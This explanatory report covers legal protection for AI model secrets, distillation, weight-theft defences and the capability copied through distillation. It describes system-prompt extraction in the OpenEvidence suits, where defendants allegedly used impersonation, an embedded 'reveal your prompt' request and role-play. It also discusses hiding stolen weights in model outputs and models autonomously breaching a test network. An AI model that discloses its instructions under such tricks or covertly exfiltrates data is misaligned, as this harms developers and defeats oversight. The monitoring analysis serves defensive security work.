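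The information must be secret, which means that people who could profit from it don't generally know it and couldn't readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the definition referred to what "the public" knew. The change matters in a specialised field like AI. Hardly anyone outside the industry knows how developers adjust a learning rate during training, but a method for doing so isn't a trade secret if researchers at rival companies generally know it.

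The information must also be valuable because it is secret. Potential value is enough, so a training method that a developer has tested but not yet used in a product can qualify.

Finally, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Measures can be reasonable and still fail, so a developer doesn't lose its rights merely because a foreign intelligence service got past its defences. For language models, the law firm Steptoe suggests blocking prompts designed to make the model reveal its instructions, limiting repeated queries, and keeping sensitive logic out of the parts of the system that answer customers.

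The owner of a valid trade secret must still show misappropriation, which usually involves what the statute calls improper means. These include theft, bribery, electronic spying, misrepresentation, and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering (studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works), independent derivation, and every other lawful way of getting information.

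The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same three conditions and also permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. It differs in two ways that could help AI developers. A valid contract can take away the right to reverse engineer a product that someone lawfully holds, whereas the American definition has no such exception. The directive also forbids acquiring a secret by conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", and a court could well apply that phrase to the use of thousands of fake accounts. The developer would still have to show that whoever ran the accounts had obtained a secret.

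### Why rivals may work a secret out

In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court said that trade secret law doesn't prevent discovery "by fair and honest means", such as independent invention and reverse engineering (quoted in the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*). A patent does exclude independent inventors, but its holder has to publish the invention and loses the monopoly after about twenty years. If trade secret law gave the same protection, few inventors would accept those terms.

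The manual adds that competitors may look harder for a solution once a secret invention is in public use, as DeepSeek perhaps did after OpenAI released o1.

American courts and legislatures accept reverse engineering even when the product contains other secrets. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in the American Bar Association's handbook on the 1996 act, reports that every state's trade secret law permits it and that the Supreme Court has called it an "essential part of innovation".

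Reverse engineering a language model is unusual, though, because customers see only its answers and can't open it up as they could a machine they had bought.

Publication ends a trade secret, even if a thief published the information, because information that competitors generally know no longer meets the definition. A court can order the thief to pay damages but can't restore the secrecy. It isn't always clear when a leak has spread widely enough to end the secret. Someone who downloaded LLaMA's weights on the first day of the leak in March 2023, knowing where they came from, might have misappropriated a trade secret. A year later, copies were all over the internet, and Meta would have struggled to argue that the file was still secret.

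The statute also bars someone who receives a trade secret by mistake from using or disclosing it if they learn that it is a secret before materially changing their position, for example by building a business on it.

### Stolen weights

Model weights are the easiest case. Tishler (2026) thinks, in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, that frontier weights and the training methods behind them comfortably meet the definition of a trade secret. An outsider who breaks into a network and copies the weights has used improper means on any reading, and so has an employee who copies them in breach of a duty of secrecy. A company that buys the weights is also liable if it had reason to know that the seller stole them.

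Trade secret rights in a stolen model are hard to enforce in practice. The owner has to identify the thief, prove that the thief's model is a copy, and find a court whose orders the thief must obey. A foreign intelligence service won't pay damages. An injunction against one company doesn't stop others from using copies that the company has already passed on.

Prosecutors have won a case about AI secrets in which they had documents to show the jury. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was found guilty on 14 counts in January 2026. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of material. The files concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, but did not include model weights. The case shows that criminal law can reach an insider who copies files, but leaves open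 how a court would handle a stolen model that someone had since retrained.

### What an employee may take to a new job

An engineer who leaves a company remembering its training methods is harder to sue than one who leaves with files. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, the guidance for juries is *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*. It allows facts that an employee has memorised to be trade secrets if they meet the usual conditions, but excludes the skills, talents and abilities that the employee developed at work.

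A former employee might break the law by telling a new employer the exact mixture of data in an unreleased model, but may freely use a good sense of when a training run is going wrong. Most tacit knowledge is probably free to use in this way, so developers have little legal protection for the part of their methods that outsiders find hardest to copy.

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI tested what a hiring company may do. In August 2025, xAI sued its former senior engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who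 moved there at around the same time.

xAI's new complaint, filed in March, concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains the theory. xAI said OpenAI knew that its next ChatGPT update couldn't match Grok 4 on complex reasoning, and that it was behind in reinforcement learning, which Li understood. xAI therefore wanted the judge to treat the request for a presentation as a request for secrets.

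Lin refused. Employers routinely ask candidates about earlier projects, and she wrote that a ruling for xAI could "potentially expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". xAI also objected to OpenAI's efforts to work out where Li would fit in, but Lin considered these equally routine, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't bring the same claim again.

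The decision follows from the statute, which treats inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Asking a candidate an open question isn't inducement if the candidate can answer it without revealing anything confidential. xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets. OpenAI says it never employed Li or acquired any of xAI's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's separate suit against Li was still pending in June.

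This puts most of the legal risk on the engineer. It also puts the former employer at a disadvantage, because the best evidence of what a rival did with a secret is inside the rival's company. A court normally lets the employer search the rival's records only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if xAI's case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI actually used the secrets, which the judge never had to consider.

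Apple has made a broader accusation against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple says it has reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its confidential information when they moved to OpenAI, and it calls this "misappropriation at the organizational level". These are allegations, but they bear on the issue on which xAI lost. Eight people changing jobs proves little about their new employer, but if Apple can show that a dozen recruits each brought confidential material, a court could more easily infer that OpenAI encouraged it or knew about it.

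### Whether distillation takes a secret

A company that distils a rival's model collects only answers, which the rival sells to the public. Sokhansanj argues that this alone defeats most trade secret claims, because an owner must make reasonable efforts to keep its information secret and a developer gives ordinary answers to anyone with an account. He thinks developers can't rely on copyright instead, because the law doesn't recognise an AI system as an author and protects its output only where a human contributed enough.

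Sokhansanj also considers the developers' best reply, which is that a distiller with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more about a model than any ordinary customer could. He answers that a legitimate customer could still have received each output. He would see the matter differently if distillers were getting complete hidden reasoning traces or the model's probabilities for each possible next token, but he says there is no evidence of this.

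That last point is weaker than the rest, since Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's traces. The accusation doesn't show that Moonshot succeeded, but a hidden trace that a rival obtained by trickery would be a much better candidate for a trade secret than an answer the developer had sold.

The most useful precedent for developers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Compulife let anyone look up quotes from its database of life insurance prices on a public website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, which the court estimated would have taken a person thousands of hours. As Tishler explains, the judges accepted that no single quote was secret but held that taking so many by machine could still be improper. Compulife had implicitly allowed people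 to look up as many quotes as they could by hand, but a bot could take far more. The judges compared this to taking aerial photographs of a secret that is exposed only from above.

Tishler can easily see a court applying the same reasoning to distillation. Nobody could have typed the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. One version of the argument, which she quotes from another analysis, treats everything the model has learned as the secret. The developer has spent billions on it and has chosen to let customers use it only through a service the developer controls.

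Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code. The database is an important difference because Compulife's prices were already in a table, and a bot copied a large part of it by collecting quotes. Claude generates its answers on request, and 13 million of them are not a copy of Claude. The student model has its own weights, even if it learns to do some of the same work.

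The comparison is also weak because Compulife ran its website for people, while AI developers sell access meant for other companies' software. A large business can send millions of requests with the developer's approval, so volume alone doesn't show that anything improper has happened.

A distiller's use of a false identity only partly helps the developer's case. Misrepresentation is an improper means under the statute, so a distiller that lies about who it is has a weaker defence than one that signs up honestly. But the lie matters only if it gives the distiller access to a secret, and information already open to the public isn't secret.

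Sokhansanj's argument about ordinary answers seems stronger under present law, though Tishler found no published decision that directly addresses the question. A developer would have a better claim over hidden traces, if it could show that a rival had obtained them.

Even if a court accepted the *Compulife* argument, the developer would have to prove that its model's answers were used for training, not just validation. Musk testified that it is standard practice to use other companies' models to validate one's own. Tishler points out that validation and distillation can look alike from outside, since both involve sending many structured questions and saving the answers.

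She also asks about a start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model without knowing that the model's maker distilled it from someone else's. The statute applies to people who had "reason to know" of a misappropriation, and it isn't clear when that would include a start-up several steps removed. It has probably become harder to claim ignorance since September 2026, when American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies.

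### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

Courts came closest to deciding whether tricking a model is misappropriation in three lawsuits that OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, brought in 2025. Two of them concerned its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a customer asks anything. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) describes the complaint against a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get past a restriction on non-medical use, then sent dozens of prompts designed to make the model reveal how it worked.

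In June 2025, OpenEvidence sued another competitor, Doximity, on similar grounds. According to Steptoe, one of the prompts in that case asked about the antibiotic bacitracin and then told the assistant to reveal its own prompt. Others had it play a character who was allowed to recite its rules. The defendants later admitted causing queries about a system prompt to be sent.

OpenEvidence regards the prompt as one of its "crown jewels". Troutman (2025) sets out the likely arguments on each side. To help show that it took reasonable measures, OpenEvidence could point out that its terms forbade such attacks, that it monitored for them and that it acted quickly once it found one. The defendants could argue that what they did was reverse engineering. They told the court that the information wasn't secret because any member of the public could have asked the assistant for it.

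The court never ruled on this, because OpenEvidence amended its complaint and dropped the trade secret and copyright claims. It kept its breach of contract claims, which survived a further motion to dismiss. Companies drop claims for many reasons, but OpenEvidence evidently thought its contract was the safer basis for a lawsuit.

The other two cases also ended without a ruling on secrecy. After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 to pursue those allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The suit against Veracity Health was the closest to distillation. OpenEvidence accused Veracity of asking more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build an imitation, but didn't claim misappropriation of trade secrets, perhaps because anyone who uses a model can observe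 its answers.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the two companies told the court on 31 October that they had settled. Sokhansanj mentions a settled suit that involved both jailbreaking and a trade secret claim. He may have confused two cases, since OpenEvidence made the trade secret claim against Pathway but settled with Veracity.

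### Contracts and computer fraud

A contract claim is attractive because it doesn't require a secret. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms contain similar restrictions. A developer that can identify a customer who broke these terms can sue for breach.

But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it may not cover groups like Vicuna's makers, who trained on conversations other people had posted. It also does little against a company that signed up under a false name and is based in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

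Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the terms can turn lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation. The statute's wording makes this doubtful, because it refers to breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy". A promise not to train a rival model doesn't oblige customers to keep the answers secret, and customers often publish them.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, might apply to how a distiller gains access to a model. It forbids people to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation they have, and it allows victims to sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, a case about a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose didn't make the search a crime under the act. Sokhansanj concludes that a customer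 who is allowed to query a model doesn't usually break this law by training on the answers, even if the terms forbid it.

He thinks the act could still apply to someone who evades a ban. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's details to log in to a state website that was open to the public, and had extracted protected records. A company that Anthropic has banned also gets past a barrier when it returns through false accounts and proxies. The comparison isn't exact, because the banned company receives the same kind of answers as any other customer, while the defendants in *Cuomo* reached records that the state was protecting. But it's a better argument than the trade secret one, because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are secret.

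### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering sanctions that would avoid most of these questions. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still calling on the federal government to pass it.

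As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would target "model extraction attacks", which are unauthorised efforts to extract a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Extraction counts as an attack if the querying bypasses access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the output. Officials could infer the purpose of the querying from the number of queries, the coordination between accounts, or the timing of another model's development.

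Any one of the three conditions would be enough, so a foreign company that signed up under its own name and broke only the terms of service would count as an attacker, although after *Van Buren* it would probably not have committed a computer crime. Developers would have considerable influence over who could face sanctions, because they write the terms.

The bill would require the government to identify attackers and the resellers who supply them with accounts, and to publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could block their property in the United States. The bill would apply beyond China, because its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person, such as a French developer, who carries out an extraction attack. It would not cover American companies that distil each other's models.

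The official cost estimate suggests a fairly small programme. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the programme to need the equivalent of five full-time employees and to cost $35 million through 2031. It also expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties.

H.R. 8283 doesn't classify extraction as trade secret theft. IAPS wants Congress to add that the attackers "are deemed" to have taken part in activity connected to significant theft of trade secrets, which would help make them subject to sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property. The proposal suggests that the existing definition may not cover distillation. Sokhansanj opposes the idea because he fears that a definition written for foreign adversaries would spread to private lawsuits and give developers a new right over what others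 do with their models' answers.

A bipartisan group of senators introduced a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), on 5 August, and it went to the Senate's banking committee the same day. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) says the bill would also expose foreign attackers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them.

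In October, two members of the House proposed a milder measure that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing among makers of open models.

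### Duties to disclose

Other laws require developers to reveal some of what they would rather keep secret. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, in effect since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested a model, give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the training content. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets.

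A document that a regulator receives in confidence can remain a trade secret because rivals still don't know what it contains, although its owner must also trust the regulator's security. Publishing information ends its trade secret protection, so how much a developer gives up depends on how detailed the public summary has to be. A rival learns very little from "We used licensed books and public websites", but a list of the books and websites could save it months of testing which data to use.

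AI developers face pressure in Europe to disclose more detail. According to Steptoe, recommendations adopted in March 2026 call for an itemised list of every copyrighted work that a developer used for training. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, the EU's highest court confirmed a person's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, even where the company claims a trade secret. The company doesn't necessarily have to explain the algorithm itself.

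These rules mostly concern the choice of data, and none of them requires a developer to publish its weights or training code. A rival that learns which data a developer used still has to obtain it, clean it and pay for the training run.

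## Whether model weights can be guarded against theft

Trade secret law can do little once a thief has the weights, so a developer has to prevent the theft. Even if the developer succeeds, it still has to worry about distillation, which doesn't require a break-in.

### Why size helps the defender

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second can transfer the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. If the data centre's equipment limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the same transfer takes 1,000 days, by which time the model would be nearly three years old.

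A cap on how much data can leave a data centre works even if the defender doesn't know which employee took a bribe or which program had a flaw. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a paper about compressing text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that compression weakens this protection because a smaller file takes less time to move.

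A cap on outbound data doesn't protect training methods, because an idea that fits in a sentence would get through any cap. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore proposed a separate set of security levels for training methods.

A cap on outgoing data must leave room for customers' answers, which leave through the same exit. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day. That is about 30 kilobytes, so one gigabyte a day would serve roughly 33,000 people. Ten million people would need 300 gigabytes a day, and a cap at that level would let a terabyte out in less than four days. Images and video require far more data. A developer could split its customers among many data centres to reduce the traffic at each exit, but then each centre would hold a full copy of the weights.

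RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and they argued heatedly over output limits. Some considered the limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers. Others thought the limits wouldn't work and would badly damage the service. Which view is right probably depends on how many people use the model. A developer can set a tight cap on a model that a few hundred of its own researchers use, but not on a popular chatbot.

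*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests two ways to lower a cap on outgoing data while still serving customers. A developer could compress its model's answers before sending them, since text generally compresses better than weights do. It could also put its best model under a very low cap and have it answer only short questions from a weaker model. The weaker model would write the full reply to the customer, which would presumably be worse than the best model's own.

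### Checking the answers

A developer can also check that the data leaving its servers is the model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for cases where an intruder controls the machines running the model and tries to hide stolen weights in its answers.

The check relies on how a language model writes. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random-number generator picks one. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same tokens again. The developer logs the seed for every answer, and a separate, trusted machine re-examines a random sample. If somebody has altered an answer to carry hidden data, it will contain tokens that the model wouldn't have produced.

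Repeat runs don't match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have gone more than one way. This leaves an intruder a little room, and the researchers calculated how much. If the checker would accept any of |A| tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most

log₂ |A| bits.

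An intruder can hide no data at a position in the model's output where only one token is acceptable, and at most one bit where two are. The sum over all positions limits how much data can leave unnoticed, however the intruder hides it.

The largest model in the tests was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights. The check cut the amount of data that could leave unnoticed to less than 0.5%, so stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That is close to the seven months by which Chinese developers have trailed American ones on average, according to Just Security. By the time a Chinese thief had the whole model, Chinese developers could probably match it.

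Checking takes little computing power because a machine can check a finished answer in a single pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it, and only has to check a sample. False alarms could be a bigger burden. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its introduction gives 0.01%. For every million honest tokens checked, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100, and the security team has to decide which ones to investigate.

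Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the intruder can't tamper with the logs or the checking machine, has no other way to send data out, and can't steal the hardware. They leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that give the model more freedom in its choice of tokens. Frontier models are far larger than the ones they tested.

### Encrypted hardware

Developers often run their models on rented machines, so they also need protection from whoever has access to the hardware. Confidential computing, a set of security features in some chips, encrypts data as it moves between the processor and the AI chips and blocks access by the cloud company's own software. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it wasn't yet ready for everyday use.

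*CloakLM* reports that this protection adds roughly 10–20% more delay and that most models still run without it. The protection also has gaps. Every connected component must support it, and the weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's memory because decrypting them at every read would slow the model too much. The chip blocks unauthorised software from reading that memory, but someone with physical access to the hardware might get around the block.

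*CloakLM* proposes scattering a model's weights across memory, so that a raw copy of the memory contains them out of order. This barely slows the model, but the researchers aim only to make theft harder. An intruder who controls the operating system could still put the weights back in order.

Hardware that would better protect weights is still at the planning stage. *AI Security Priorities* ranked the most important work ahead in AI security, based on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. It placed confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights eighth.

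### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study also set out five security levels, which developers and their critics still use. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
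| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND uses "routine operations" to mean those that the leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year. These states give top priority to only a handful of operations.

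RAND considered weights easier to guard than a model's design, which many engineers need to know. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights file itself, so a developer can let staff run experiments on the model through software that doesn't reveal the weights. But a strong defence in one place doesn't make up for a weak one elsewhere, because a thief could steal a forgotten copy from a less secure machine.

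The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out any attacker. Others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that a developer must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out detailed requirements for it. The weights would stay inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on bandwidth would keep them there even if every other measure failed, and anyone moving more data than the limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Traffic between two linked sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers,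 so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose it.

A network with no outside connections can't serve customers over the internet. It would suit a model that a developer keeps for its own research, but developers earn money from the models they sell. RAND thought that selling access to a model protected at level 5 would need further research and new hardware.

### Where developers stand

Developers say little about how well they protect their weights. Google DeepMind has claimed RAND's security level 2, and its safety framework recommends up to about level 4 for a model that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts frontier developers at about level 3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, but expected this to become rarer.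 A developer that allows this practice doesn't fully meet level 2.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". If level 3 is about right, developers can usually keep out criminals but not the intelligence services of leading states, which supporters of secrecy worry about most.

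### Leaks on record

The known leaks did not involve state hackers. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to outside researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted them online. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online, and the French developer Mistral confirmed that it came from one of Mistral's models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early customer. RAND cites press reports of both leaks to support its statement that a leading model has leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice.

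Both developers had given the weights to people outside the company. An output cap at their own data centres would have made no difference, because the developers had approved the transfers. The obvious remedy is to let outsiders use the model without sending them the weights, as developers of closed models mostly do now.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and none from 2026 seems to be public either. Because thefts can go unreported, this is only weak evidence that the defences work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 as perhaps Anthropic's most significant recent lapse. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Reaching a running model is much less serious than copying its weights, since the owner can cut off access once it notices.

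### When break-ins become cheap

RAND sorted attackers by their resources and capabilities, and AI is changing what an attacker can do on a small budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had strengthened the network's security and, unlike in earlier tests, had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

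GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute considers the result a lower bound.

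The missing security team matters more here than the setup mistake. RAND advises developers at level 3 to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps because the attacker works there or has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. An attacker inside the network must still get a terabyte out of it. If that takes days or months, the security team has time to notice, because a developer at level 3 monitors access to its weights continuously.

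Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the best-defended targets are still hard for AI models to attack. The company, which tests models for AI developers, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. The figures don't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

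The $168 also leaves out the cost of getting a model that will help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want fuller access for security work. These measures should stop many criminals for now, but they wouldn't stop a state with its own comparable model. Once an open-weight model becomes this capable, anyone can remove its safeguards.

Developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, as the makers of Firefox did with Mythos Preview. But if expert hacking becomes cheap, criminals could attempt operations that only states could manage in 2024, and the measures RAND listed for level 3 might no longer keep them out. A cap on outgoing data should hold up better, as long as the intruder can't change it, because even a skilled intruder needs 1,000 days to move a terabyte at one gigabyte a day. At level 4, RAND therefore tells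 developers to stop relying on software for their most critical protections and to build the limit into the hardware.

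## How much capability distillation copies

A rival that can't get a model's weights can still buy its answers and train another model on them. Researchers can measure how much capability this copies in small experiments, where they control the training data. For frontier models, outsiders have to estimate it from counts of suspicious queries, release dates and anonymous sources.

### What students learn in experiments

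Early results suggested that distillation copied little capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its output. Human raters judged the imitation models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests, the models closed almost none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had copied ChatGPT's fluent style but not its knowledge. Luke Sernau's memo at Google, written that spring, relied partly on the same kind of ratings.

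DeepSeek got a very different result in January 2025. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes two ways of training the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. A base model has only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning alone, solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary school students. The other copy was trained without reinforcement learning, by imitating about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had assembled with its stronger R1 model, most of them with full reasoning traces. It solved 72.6%, or nearly eight more of the contest's 30 questions. R1 itself solved 79.8%.

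The two results conflict less than they appear to. The biggest change since 2023 was probably the reasoning trace, which gave the student the method, the false starts and the checks as well as the answer. DeepSeek also started from a much better base model and could discard traces that ended in a wrong answer. Its tests were narrower too. A student can learn from traces how to work through contest problems, but it can't learn facts that the traces never mention, which is where the 2023 students did badly.

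DeepSeek was distilling its own model, however, and had every trace in full. A company copying Claude or ChatGPT usually doesn't.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of what a student takes from a trace. Researchers use the term "thought anchors" for sentences that strongly affect everything that follows in a trace, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". In the experiment, a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion read the same 128 traces, and the sentences were ranked by how much attention each model paid to them. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the two rankings rose only from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after, so the student's ranking was already similar to the teacher's. That fits the idea that traces partly teach a model to use abilities it already has, though one pair of small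 models isn't enough evidence to confirm it.

Even a company with unlimited access to the best model in the world would still have to work out how to learn from it. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons nobody predicted. His later post, *How distillation is used today*, adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model than one would expect. Two leading open projects struggled to update their training recipes to use the strongest models as teachers.

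### What the student still has to do for itself

Imitation is one stage in training a frontier model, and possibly a shrinking one. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that commentators have oversold its effect on Chinese progress. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other developers' models, so he has practical experience of the method and also a reason to play it down. His argument goes like this:

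1. Developers use distilled data mainly as a "cold start", which gets a model to the point where it solves some hard problems some of the time.
2. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
3. In that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use.
4. A developer can manage without the cold start, at some cost in computing power.
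5. So a developer that lost access to American models would slow down somewhat but keep improving.

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely and its failures less likely. Another model's attempts contain steps that the student would rarely take, and they leave out the mistakes that it actually makes. Lambert points out that generating attempts uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and that the student has to generate them itself, on its own developer's chips.

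For the fourth step, Beren relies on DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. It solved 71.0% of the same AIME problems, compared with R1's 79.8%. R1 had both worked examples to start from and extra training stages, so the examples explain at most part of the roughly 9-point gap. On the much smaller Qwen model, imitation beat reinforcement learning by almost 26 points. Starting from worked examples therefore seems to matter most to developers with small models and little computing power, and less to the companies that US officials worry about.

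Beren's second and third steps are weaker than they look, because a teacher can help with reinforcement learning without supplying any attempts. He says the usual bottleneck is the supply of varied problems that a student can't cheat on. Anthropic reports that some campaigns tried to get such problems from Claude by having it produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks. The teacher can also mark the student's work, as DeepSeek had Claude do. Lambert doubts that this helped DeepSeek much, since there were few exchanges and he considers AI graders unreliable. On the supply of data, Beren answers that American developers "distil" too, by paying human experts to solve problems and write out their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts, and its developers copy models because that is cheaper and less trouble.

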